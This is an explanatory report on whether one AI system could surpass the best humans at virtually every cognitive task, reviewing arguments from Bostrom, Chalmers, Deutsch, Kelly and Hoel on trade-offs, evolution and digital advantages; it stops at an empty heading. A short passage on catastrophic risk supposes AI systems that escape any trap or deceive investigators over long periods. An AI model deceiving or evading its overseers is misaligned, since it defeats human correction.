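# Is a Maximally Capable AI Possible? The Argument from the Absence of Constraints, and the Case Against It

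## The argument and the three claims it can support

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people at almost everything, from making scientific discoveries to judging wisely and dealing with other people. This is the usual definition, and it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). It leaves open whether the intellect is a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community because they do many things much worse than a single person; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats the later wording from Bostrom's 2014 book, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all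 domains of interest".

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Since definitions of superintelligence differ so much, this report uses the term *superhuman generalist* for one system that outperforms the best humans in virtually every cognitive domain.

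Nobody has built one. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Some people argue all the same that a superhuman generalist must be possible, because nothing known about evolution or engineering rules it out. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. For each cognitive ability, a system can perform at or above the level of the best human.
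2. No known constraint of evolution or engineering prevents one agent from having all these abilities together.
3. What no constraint forbids is possible.
4. So one agent can have them all.

A *constraint* is anything that makes a design or a combination of abilities unattainable, whether a law of nature, a theorem, a cost or a limit of the building process. "Ubermensch" is a nickname for the agent in the conclusion. The word comes from Nietzsche, but the argument doesn't use his ideas.

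The closest written version comes from AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI. It argues that superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible because human brains exist, nobody knows a reason to think they are near the limit of possible intelligence, and machines escape some limits on brains, such as the size of the skull. But the conclusion is about a set of systems that together match humans at virtually everything and substantially beat them at some things. It does not claim that one agent would have all these abilities.

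The evidence that each ability can reach the best human level comes from different people, such as the best mathematician and the best diplomat. As AI Impacts concedes, no single brain performs every task at the level of the best brain for that task, so no existing brain is proof that the combination is possible. If each brain had room for the information needed in only one career, a machine that could do any career would have to store far more than a brain does and might cost far more. Premise 1 can therefore be true of every ability taken separately while premise 2 is false, and the argument depends mostly on premise 2.

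The conclusion is also vague, because "can" has several meanings and "have them all" does not specify how good the agent has to be.

### What "can" means

An agent is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction. It is *physically possible* if it is consistent with the laws of nature, even if no one could find the design or afford to build it. It is *feasible as engineering* if people with realistic knowledge, time and money could build it. A radio that sends messages faster than light is, as far as anyone can tell, logically possible but not physically possible.

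Something can be physically possible and still out of reach. AI Impacts gives the example of recreating the water of Niagara Falls in exactly the configuration it had over the last ten minutes. That configuration is physically possible, since it just occurred, but deliberately producing it again may remain intractable forever. Another example is a hash function, which scrambles a message into a short code. Writing down an input that produces a given code would take a few seconds, but finding that input may be hopeless.

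The logical possibility of a maximally capable AI is easy to grant. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter on the benefits people expect from such systems, accepts it even for an entity with superlative capacities along every dimension of intelligence, but objects that we have no idea how to build one. Showing only that such an AI is logically possible therefore establishes very little, and the interesting versions of the argument concern physics and engineering.

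For those versions, the best-known support for premise 3 comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), he proposes to express all fundamental physics in terms of which transformations can be caused to happen and which cannot. In a passage quoted in *Travelling at the speed of light*, he concludes that every transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. He reasons that if technology could never achieve something, no matter what anyone knew, this permanent failure would be a regularity in nature. Since regularities have explanations, he argues, this one would be explained by a law of nature or a consequence of one.

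Even if Deutsch is right, his principle covers what no law forbids, whereas premise 2 covers only what no *known* constraint forbids, so the argument needs some reason to think the two coincide. The principle also applies only "given the right knowledge". Deutsch told the journalist John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that the laws of physics are the only insuperable impediment to creating knowledge. But the knowledge might still take a thousand years to find, and an engineer with a budget would call the project infeasible.

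AI Impacts tries to argue directly from physical possibility to engineering feasibility. It names two natural reasons why a possible object might be intractable to make: nobody can turn its description into usable instructions, or following the instructions would require impossibly fine control over matter. Neither seems to apply to a superhuman mind, so "in the absence of other evident defeaters" its physical possibility strongly suggests that people could build one. This is reasonable, but it again infers from not seeing an obstacle that there probably is none, so anyone who distrusts that kind of inference in premise 3 will also distrust this argument.

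### Trade-offs, the Pareto front and headroom

A *trade-off* exists when improving one ability requires giving up some of another. Suppose engineers can build exactly three designs for a given price. Each design gets a score from 0 to 100 on a test of mathematical proof and another on a test of negotiation, where 100 is the best performance the task allows.

| Design | Proof | Negotiation | Average |
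|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| C | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Design C scores lower than both A and B on both tests, so an engineer who starts with C can improve both abilities by switching to either design. In choosing between A and B, the engineer can gain 50 points in negotiation only by losing 50 points in proof. A and B make up the *Pareto front*, the set of designs in which nobody can improve one ability without worsening another.

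Whether A and B count as superhuman generalists in this example depends on how well people do on the same two tests. If the best human mark is 30 on each test, both designs qualify, because each beats the best humans on both tests. The trade-off between A and B is unchanged. If the best human mark is 60, neither design qualifies. So the existence of trade-offs does not refute the argument. An opponent has to show that no design on the front beats the best humans on every ability that counts.

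Combining abilities could severely weaken them. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* imagines one system that scores (100, 5, 5) on three abilities and another that scores (5, 100, 5). Combined in one brain, they score (21, 21, 5). The numbers are invented, and the post claims only that such a result does not seem impossible. A defender of premise 2 has to rule out such a loss, or at least show that the combined system would still outperform people.

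All of this assumes a fixed budget. The composition principle of constructor theory, as stated in *Constructor theory of time* (2025), requires that possible tasks combine into possible tasks. With a larger budget, someone could put A and B in one box, add a switch that sends each problem to the better of the two, and score 90 on both tests. But the box costs at least twice as much as either design, so the trade-off remains at the original price. Any claim that abilities can or cannot be combined should therefore specify a budget. Whether the box counts as one agent is a separate question, but such terms are used broadly. Genewein and colleagues, for example, allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances.

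*Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best performance possible. In the example, the best humans score 30, so each test has 70 points of headroom. AI Impacts observes that noughts and crosses has none, because people can already play it perfectly, while Go appears to have plenty. It adds that a machine could still do tasks with no headroom faster or more cheaply, but says it has seen no careful accounting of headroom across tasks. Because no machine will get better results at noughts and crosses than a careful adult, "better than every human at everything" is strictly false, which is why the definition of a superhuman generalist includes the word "virtually".

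### Three conclusions of very different strength

People who say that a maximally capable AI is possible may mean any of three things.

People who say a maximally capable AI is possible may mean a superhuman generalist, such as one system that proves theorems better than the best mathematicians, diagnoses illness better than the best physicians and negotiates better than the best diplomats.

They may mean the *best possible agent for given resources*, a system with the highest average performance possible on a stated set of tasks using a given amount of matter, energy, time and data. An example would be the best possible program for playing chess and Go on a particular laptop at ten seconds a move.

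Or they may mean a *perfect agent*, which performs every task as well as the task allows, with no limit on knowledge or computation. A perfect safe-cracker, for example, opens every combination lock on the first try. The task allows this because some sequence of turns opens the lock, and only ignorance of the sequence could prevent it.

The argument best supports the claim that a superhuman generalist is possible. A constraint would rule one out only if it held at or below the level of the best humans, and it would be something of a coincidence if the limit on all minds were at the human level. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, reports his view that we can be confident a synthetic intelligence could be much smarter than a biological one, even though we do not know how smart it could be. The argument is weaker on whether one system can have all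 the required abilities together, because evidence that each ability can exceed the human level does not show that one design can exceed it in all of them.

The argument adds almost nothing to the case that a best possible agent exists. A computer with *n* bits of storage can start in at most 2ⁿ different states, counting every program and all the data it could hold. Each starting state earns some expected average score on the stated tasks within the time allowed, and a finite list of scores has a highest entry. So the laptop has a best program, or several tied for best, and we can show this without examining evolution or engineering. For machines built from any arrangement of matter, the list may be infinite, and designs might approach a limit that none of them reaches.

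But we can't infer from this easy result how good the best agent is. The best program that can run on a pocket calculator, for example, is not a superhuman generalist. The agent with the best average also doesn't have to be good at everything. If proof counts double in the example above, A averages 73 and B only 57, but A is still poor at negotiation. And the absence of constraints could not explain why a best agent exists, because if nothing constrained its design, someone could improve it, and it would not be the best.

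The argument fails outright for the perfect agent because premise 2 is false. Genewein and colleagues list limits on any intelligent system, including the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, and the existence of problems that no computer can solve. They also describe AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. By their definition, AIXI is the upper limit of machine intelligence, and no computer can run it exactly. But AIXI is not perfect in the sense used here, because it achieves the highest reward on average across all computable environments rather than in each one. It starts out not knowing which environment it is in, so it would have to guess when faced with the safe.

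People can easily treat an argument for one of these conclusions as if it supported another. For example, someone argues that a superhuman generalist is possible, which is at least plausible, and then reasons about its behaviour as though they had shown that a perfect agent is possible.

### Why it matters for catastrophic risk, and where people stand

Some accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe assume an opponent with no weak points. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel complains that the AI in such thought experiments resembles a television hero who can cleverly escape any trap because the writers arrange it. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* also holds that discussions of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, usually assume a maximally intelligent system. If every mind that can be built has gaps in its abilities,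 defenders can look for them. For example, a patient investigator might catch an AI that is brilliant at breaking into computers but mediocre at long deception. But if an agent can be superhuman at everything at once, plans that count on a gap are worthless. This doesn't mean that a system must be maximal to be dangerous. Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, expects many or most of the problems to appear short of full superintelligence.

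Defenders of combination hold that a builder can join superior abilities in one system without falling below the best humans at any of the important ones. Hoel holds that every mind is a compromise, because "being good at some things makes it harder to do others". He thinks the likely future is many specialised machine intelligences, each fitted to its niche like a species. His earlier essay, *superintelligence is a free lunch*, traces the dispute to whether one pictures intelligence as a single scale with rocks at one end and a godlike AI at the other. He also reports a more careful opposing view, that something much smarter than us in the domains we are good at *may* be possible, since we do not fully know the formal constraints on building intelligences. This view is very nearly the numbered argument, but with a weaker conclusion.

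More radical critics deny that machines can reach even human-level generality. If they can identify the constraint that prevents this, premise 2 is false, at least for machines. Genewein and colleagues take a position between the enthusiasts and Hoel. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but insist a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

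## The case that superior abilities can be combined in one system

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a careful argument that machines will come to far exceed people. He uses three labels. An *AI* is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. An *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and an *AI++* is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

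1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers expects AI within centuries and each later step within decades. He attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

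Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom object to the second argument on the grounds that intelligence might evolve on very few planets. Anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one of those planets, so our own existence doesn't show that the process is easy. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers finds this objection worrying enough to rely mainly on the brain simulation argument.

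To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers assumes that people will produce AI by an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. The step to AI+ follows almost automatically from that definition, so the argument depends mainly on whether the method will be extendible. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at it. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is just a more faithful copy of the same intellect. But programs and learning algorithms nearly always leave room for improvement. Chalmers thinks people will either reach AI by an extendible method or use a brain simulation to find one soon afterwards.

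The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that a small, finite extension is enough at this stage, since the method only has to take a machine from the human level to somewhat above it. This seems right. To reject this step, an opponent would have to claim that the method stops being extendable at almost exactly the human level. Genewein and colleagues expect the first machine with median human ability on most cognitive tasks to be superhuman on many of them already.

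The step from AI+ to AI++ is shakier. Here Chalmers needs a *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total never exceeds about 21%. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2013), expects the gains to shrink, because self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. He adds that even very intelligent people who spend their lives studying intelligence don't become more intelligent. One reader replied that people have no good way to modify their own brains, but a machine with access to its source code could modify itself.

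Chalmers reports a parody of his argument that a teacher put to him at a talk. A superteacher could teach even better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion" that would leave existing education far behind. Nobody expects this, because we may not know how to train the first superteacher, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better. Chalmers thinks a defender can argue that designing AI differs from teaching, but he concedes that his argument's success may depend largely on whether the proportionality thesis holds.

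A superhuman generalist doesn't have to be an AI++, however. A machine only 21% more intelligent than the most intelligent human is an AI+. But the definition of AI+ doesn't require breadth, so a machine could have the highest overall intelligence and still negotiate worse than the best diplomats.

### Abilities that rise together

Chalmers also restates his argument without assuming a single scale of intelligence. He picks an ability G such that systems with more G can create systems with still more G. Programming is his example, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better still. He then picks an ability H that people care about, such as a specific kind of reasoning. G *loosely tracks* H in a class of systems if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system in the class exceeds that level of H. If this holds and G keeps growing,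 H eventually exceeds any given level.

This definition yields a short argument that one system can combine superior abilities. Suppose a hundred abilities matter, and within one class of systems programming ability loosely tracks each of them. Then for each ability there is a level of programming ability above which a system beats the best human. Any system above the highest of these hundred levels beats the best humans at all hundred abilities, so it is a superhuman generalist.

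The argument is valid, but someone who believes in severe trade-offs will reject the assumption about tracking. If programmers beyond a certain level had to be mediocre negotiators, no level of programming ability would guarantee superhuman negotiation. Chalmers calls the extent to which cognitive capacities correlate "a substantive open question" and warns that correlations found among humans may not hold among machines.

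He offers two reasons for optimism. First, the correlations have to hold only within some class of systems that people can build, so a builder can avoid designs in which they fail. Second, G may correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H, even where it correlates poorly with H itself. The second reason is plausible but supports a weaker conclusion. A programmer who can build a superb negotiator does not become one by building it. The result is two systems with one superior ability each, and someone still has to combine them.

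### Humans as an early result of evolution

Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, says that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argues that we filled that niche because we got there first. If intelligence rises slowly over evolutionary time, the first species to cross the threshold for technology will probably cross it narrowly, and will then build computers long before natural selection can take it much further. The human level would then be close to the minimum for a technological civilisation, and it would be odd if it were also close to the maximum for a mind. McDermott agrees that it would be surprising if the two levels were the same, although he doubts that AI++ is possible. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if they were even close, but says he has no knockdown argument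 that AI++ is possible.

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) make the case in more detail in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. They discuss improving people, and for any proposed improvement they ask why we have "not already evolved to be that way". They accept three kinds of answer.

"The Wisdom of Nature" gives three reasons why evolution may not have already made an improvement that we would value. The first is that conditions may have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious burden when food was scarce and is a trivial one now. The second is that evolution may never have found the improvement, because it had no access to certain tools and materials and could not start from a goal and work backwards. The third is that the improvement may not have helped our ancestors survive or reproduce, which are what natural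 selection favors. A talent for formal mathematics did little for either on the savannah. To show that beating evolution by a different standard takes no great skill, the paper gives the example of a mediocre technician who could never design a car but can still turn a BMW into a crude device for collecting rain.

All three answers apply at least as well to machines, which can have more power than a brain and whose builders can choose the goal. But the same work also contains a warning about combining abilities. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a greater capacity for abstract symbols might be worth having even if it left less of the cortex for smell, navigation or planning movements. Such a brain would be better suited to modern life but worse at navigation.

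The evolutionary case is good evidence that people are not at the top of the range for most abilities, but weaker evidence that one design can be higher on all of them. A brain can fall far short of the maximum on every ability and still be on the Pareto front for its size and energy supply. The defender's best reply is that a machine need not be limited to a brain's size and energy supply. According to Edge, Bostrom made a similar point in 2009 when he said that human brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a fixed constant.

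### Favourable variants that no one person carries

A reader who signed as Carl made a genetic argument for the same conclusion in a reply to Caplan on Econlib. He wrote that many genetic differences affect human intelligence and that nobody has all the variants that raise it. Someone with all of them, he argued, would be well past the smartest humans ever observed.

Suppose, as a simple example with invented numbers, that 10,000 places in the genome affect an ability. Each place has a favourable and an unfavourable variant, which are equally common. Suppose also that the effects are *additive*, so that each favourable copy adds the same amount whatever else the person carries. Everyone has two copies of each place, or 20,000 in total, and on average 10,000 of them are favourable. If people inherit the copies independently, the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people are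 spread around the average) is √(20,000 × ½ × ½), or about 70.7 copies. A genome in which all 20,000 copies are favourable has 10,000 more than average, which puts it 10,000 ÷ 70.7, or about 141, standard deviations above the mean.

The forum post *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* puts the frequency of people six standard deviations above the mean at one in a billion, and of people seven above at one in a trillion. If genes alone set the ability, someone at six standard deviations would have about 10,424 favourable copies, or 52% of the total, compared with 50% for the average person. Almost the whole range between the average and the maximum would therefore lie above the most gifted people alive.

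The figure of 141 is not believable, though. On the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, it corresponds to a score of about 2,200, which is meaningless because no test could distinguish it from 300. More importantly, researchers can estimate a variant's effect only by comparing people who exist, and in this example practically all of them have between 48% and 52% of the favourable copies. Almost any smooth relationship looks like a straight line over so narrow a range, but the line may not continue far beyond it. A child who kept growing at the rate she grew between her fifth and sixth birthdays would be nearly four metres tall at fifty.

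There are also reasons to expect the gains to diminish as more genetic variants are combined. If thousands of variants each make the brain slightly larger or increase its energy use, one alone is harmless, but all of them together run into the limits of the skull and the blood supply. Two variants that each help alone may do the same job, so having both is no better than having one. Some may help intelligence but damage something else. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes a related idea, "Algernon's law", which says that if evolution could have made a change to the brain but did not, the change is neutral or harmful to reproduction.

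A modest version of the argument needs the relationship to stay linear only over a short range. In the example, seven standard deviations takes 10,495 favourable copies, only 71 more than six does. The post proposes a target of seven and no higher, because changing how people are made has many risks. It also shows that the real gain can be much smaller than the predicted one. A *polygenic score* predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of a person's variants, and scores for IQ explain a little over 12% of the differences between people. The correlation between such a score and IQ is the square root of that, or about 0.35, which the post rounds down to a third. Choosing a genome 10 standard deviations up on the score would therefore raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Even that would probably put some people beyond anyone now alive.

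But IQ is a single score averaged over several kinds of problem. A genome that raises IQ does not necessarily improve skill at diplomacy or musical invention. If some genetic variants improve skill at mathematical proof but reduce skill at negotiation, no single genome can have the best variants for both.

### Specialists and a dispatcher

A builder could also make the best specialist she can for each kind of task and add a *dispatcher*, a program that reads each incoming task and sends it to one of the specialists. She would then not need a single design that is good at everything. The box with a switch in the earlier example is the simplest case, but a real dispatcher would make mistakes, which that switch never did.

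Suppose each specialist scores 95 on its own kind of task and 40 on any other, while the best human at each kind of task scores 85. If the dispatcher chooses the right specialist 90% of the time, the assembly averages 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5, which is higher than the best humans' 85. If it chooses correctly 70% of the time, the average falls to 78.5, below the best humans, even though every specialist is superhuman at its own kind of task. The assembly matches the best humans when the dispatcher is right about 82% of the time.

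An assembly that averages 89.5 may also have a serious gap. If the dispatcher always routes nine kinds of task correctly and always misroutes the tenth, the average over equal numbers of each is still 89.5, but the score on the tenth kind is 40. Whether that assembly beats people in "virtually every" domain depends on how many exceptions the phrase allows.

The bigger omission is that many problems need several skills at once. For example, a diplomat negotiating an arms treaty may have to respond to a proposal to change how often inspectors visit. Whether to accept depends on how quickly someone could hide a weapon, which is a question for an engineer. An assembly of specialists can pass that question to its engineer, but only if its negotiator realises that an innocent-looking change in the schedule raises an engineering question, and a pure specialist in negotiation may not.

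Errors also build up over a long task. If the dispatcher must choose the right specialist at each of ten steps, and each choice independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a single wrong choice spoils the result, the dispatcher has to be right about 98% of the time at each step to match the best humans in the example above.

Choosing which skill to use is itself a broad skill, because the part of the system that assigns tasks has to recognise problems from every field, which takes some knowledge of each. Combining specialists could still work, because recognising a problem is usually easier than solving it. A hospital receptionist, for example, can send patients to the right department without being able to treat them. When it is unclear which specialist suits a task, the system could also send it to several and compare their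 answers, though this would require running all of them and having some way to tell which answer was best.

Copying would make it easier to supply such an assembly with specialists. Genewein and colleagues describe how engineers could train a specialist by replaying many lifetimes of experience, run as many copies as the work required, and halt them afterwards. In one form of machine society they imagine, specialists and generalists organise themselves through something like a market. A fast enough assembly could hold a real-time conversation, unlike the scientific community in Bostrom's example.

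### What being digital adds

*Superintelligence 5* observes that you can be a better baker by baking a cake faster or by baking more cakes. Neither makes the cake taste better. A similar distinction applies to the six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that Genewein and colleagues list, all of which grow with more computing power. Here, an advantage raises ability if one system can use it to get a better result on a single task in the time allowed. If it only lets the system do more tasks equally well, it raises the quantity of work.

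**Exact copying** lets engineers reproduce a program with everything it has learned, so one excellent instance can become a million. That is a huge practical advantage over training a million people, but it increases only the quantity, and a million copies of a poor mathematician don't make a good one. The copies can finish a job sooner if it divides into parts, and they can fill different roles in a combined system once someone has trained them differently.

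**Moving between machines** lets a system survive the failure of its computer or switch to a bigger one. It doesn't directly raise ability or quantity, and any gain in ability comes from the bigger computer.

**Speed of internal processing** is harder to classify. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which reprints a list of ten advantages from Bostrom's 2014 book, puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 cycles a second and a microprocessor's at about two billion. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a rougher calculation that an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a human, even if a computer needs a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one signal from a neuron. At that rate, five years of human thought would take about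 four and a half hours.

In his original argument, Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence, but in his reply to the commentaries he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he judges it to be many levels beyond us. Whenever there is a deadline, greater speed makes a system more capable, because it can check its work, try another approach or notice an error before time runs out.

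Genewein and colleagues distinguish two ways to use extra computing power. Depth means running more steps in sequence, and breadth means doing more work in parallel. Depth helps when each step needs the result of the one before, as in a long proof, while breadth helps when a system can make many attempts and recognise a good one. Suppose each attempt at a proof independently succeeds 5% of the time. With a reliable proof checker, a hundred attempts give a 99.4% chance of at least one valid proof. Without any way to check, the system cannot tell which candidate to submit, so it is still right about 5% of the time. If the system lacks an idea that the proof requires, every attempt will fail, however many it makes.

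**Speed of input and output** mostly increases how much a system can process. Current language models can take in several books in seconds, and this becomes an ability when the answer depends on more material than a person could read in time, such as a link between results in two distant fields. Speed may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite N. Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world and of one another because they communicate so slowly, so a machine with ample bandwidth might never learn to do so. They note that training on human writing seems to give models human abstractions to some degree, but leave open whether this is enough.

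**Memory** raises ability, and of the items on the list it most directly answers the worry that one brain has room for only one career. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. If that is right, the contents of a thousand expert brains would fit into 125 gigabytes, less than the storage of many laptops. Even if the estimate is thousands of times too low, a data centre would have room for them. But a system must also find the right item in its memory, which gets harder as it stores more. Working memory is a separate limit. The same paper says people can hold four or five chunks of information in mind at once, and Bostrom thinks a larger working memory might let a machine grasp at a glance relationships that people have to work out laboriously.

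**Sharing what instances learn** also raises ability. If one copy learns surgery and another learns law, engineers may be able to give both skills to a third. Nearly identical copies can share the numerical adjustments that training makes to them. Genewein and colleagues caution that a system may not be able to learn to make decisions from records of someone else's experience alone. A doctor's case records, for example, show what happened after each treatment but may not show what would have happened after a different one. Even if engineers can transfer both skills, the third copy may not keep each of them at full strength.

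Bostrom's list includes dedicated mental modules for particular kinds of task, which Genewein and colleagues leave out, perhaps because adding them takes new design work and not just more computing power. Recognising a face takes a massive amount of computation, but people find it easier than solving a geometry problem because the brain has dedicated machinery for seeing. It seems to have similar machinery for language and for dealing with other people. AI Impacts quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a machine could also have modules for engineering, programming and business strategy. The best reason to expect that one system could combine such abilities is probably that every healthy human brain already combines several modules, which people use together without noticing. Nobody has shown how many more a single mind could coordinate.

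## The case that every mind is a compromise

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog The Technium in 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against the idea that one mind could combine superior abilities. He begins by denying that intelligence is a single quantity. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because animals think in such different ways. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly thinks every mind is a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

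That conclusion doesn't follow, because a mind that beats another at every ability is better however anyone weighs the abilities. In the earlier table, designs A and B both outscored C on proof and on negotiation, so an engineer could prefer either one to C without a single scale of intelligence. The fact that intelligence has many dimensions counts against a superhuman generalist only if raising some abilities lowers others.

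Kelly claims that abilities trade off. He writes that "you cannot optimize every dimension" and treats this as an engineering maxim that everything made or born must follow. A mind can be like a Swiss Army knife, which does many things adequately and none very well. His evidence is that two hundred years after the Industrial Revolution, physical machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than any person, but no single machine beats an average human at everything he or she does. He expects the same to be true of AI.

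The maxim compares a generalist with specialists, but a generalist machine can lose to every specialist machine and still beat every human. Dozens of chess programs are weaker than the best one and would still beat the human world champion. Nobody has had much reason to build a crane that also threads needles, so the lack of one is poor evidence that it is impossible. It is better evidence that such a machine would be expensive, because it would need the parts for both jobs.

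### An organism that is best everywhere

Hoel agrees with Kelly and adds an argument from evolution in an essay first published in July 2017 and now on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal known for surviving extreme conditions), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build this organism, though it is easy to define. Hoel thinks the same is true of a superintelligence, because a change that makes a brain better at some problems will make it worse at others.

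Biologists have a similar imaginary creature, the *Darwinian demon*, which Richard Law described in 1979. It maximises every component of fitness at once, so it breeds as soon as it is born, has infinitely many offspring and never dies. Natural selection favours each of these traits, so something must be stopping it from raising fertility and lifespan together. *The role of telomeres in the mechanisms and evolution of life-history trade-offs* treats the demon's absence as a fundamental problem for this reason. The usual answer is that animals have limited energy. *The stagnation paradox* gives the example of parents that have too large a brood and then struggle to survive long enough to breed again. *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs* concludes that all organisms should face trade-offs, because without them selection would have produced the demon.

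The lack of a Darwinian demon, an organism that maximizes every component of fitness at once, is strong evidence of trade-offs among those components. Selection has been pushing fertility and survival upwards in every lineage for billions of years, so if an animal could have more of both without giving up anything else, such an animal would probably have evolved. But selection has never pushed every cognitive ability upwards. Proving theorems, for example, would not have helped squirrels survive or reproduce. The lack of a universal genius in nature is therefore only weak evidence of trade-offs among mental abilities.

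Even a real trade-off applies only within a given budget. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* writes the trade-off as R = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where R is an animal's total resources and each u is the share that goes to one component of fitness. Suppose an animal has 10 units of food to divide between breeding and repairing its body. If it uses 7 for breeding, it has 3 left for repair. A neighbour with 20 units can use 10 for each, so it breeds faster and lives longer, even though it also faces a trade-off. An ant queen comes unusually close to being a Darwinian demon because she lives for years and lays huge numbers of eggs. She can do both partly because workers feed and guard her.

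Hoel's own claim goes beyond limited energy. He says that a mutation that raises fitness in one environment will "often, perhaps always" lower it in others. "Often" is safer, because when Bennett and Lenski (2007) bred the bacterium *E. coli* at 20 °C, the adapted bacteria generally did worse at 40 °C, but some did not.

His superorganism must also meet a much higher standard than a superhuman generalist. It has to beat the champion of every environment, which for minds would mean beating every specialised machine as well as every person. A superhuman generalist only has to beat people, who are one species with one set of strengths. A fair comparison would be an organism that outdoes one existing species at whatever that species does, which sounds far less absurd.

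### Reading trade-offs from the bodies of animals

Biologists can also look for trade-offs in measurements of living animals. The method comes from a paper by Shoval and colleagues (2012) on evolutionary trade-offs and the geometry of traits. *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis* credits that paper with giving the method a theoretical foundation. Each animal is a point on a graph whose axes are traits, such as the length and depth of a beak. For each task that matters to survival, one point, called the *archetype*, represents the best possible body for that task. Shoval and colleagues assume that performance at a task falls as a body gets further from that task's archetype.

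Suppose a bird's beak has two tasks, cracking seeds and probing flowers, and the archetypes for them are 10 units apart. A beak that lies 4 units to one side of the midpoint between them is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4, units from each archetype. Moving it straight onto the line between the archetypes would put it 5 units from each and make it better at both tasks. The same reasoning applies to any point off the line. Once a beak is on the line, moving closer to one archetype means moving away from the other. The Pareto front for two tasks is therefore the straight line between the archetypes, and for three tasks it is a triangle with a specialist at each corner. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* (Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues, 2013) shows that the edges curve slightly under more general assumptions about how performance falls with distance from an archetype.

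If the points for many species fill a triangle, the animals may be compromising between three tasks, and a biologist can look to the species at the corners for clues to what those tasks are. Szekely, Korem and colleagues (2015), in *The Mass-Longevity Triangle*, plotted log body mass against log lifespan for 2,105 warm-blooded species. The points roughly formed a triangle, with strategies like those of bats, shrews and whales at its corners and generalists in the middle. Researchers have since applied the method to human brains. *Chronic pain is linked to a resting-state neural archetype* connects chronic pain with an archetype specialised in learning from punishments.

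This work makes the claim that "every animal is a compromise" measurable, although a cloud of points can look triangular for other reasons, such as common ancestry. It applies poorly to software, however. The geometry assumes that one body has to perform every task. A bird cannot change its beak between meals, but a computer can load one program for chess and another for translation. The archetypes also describe animals made of flesh, and an engineer working with other materials may face different trade-offs.

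### The no-free-lunch theorems

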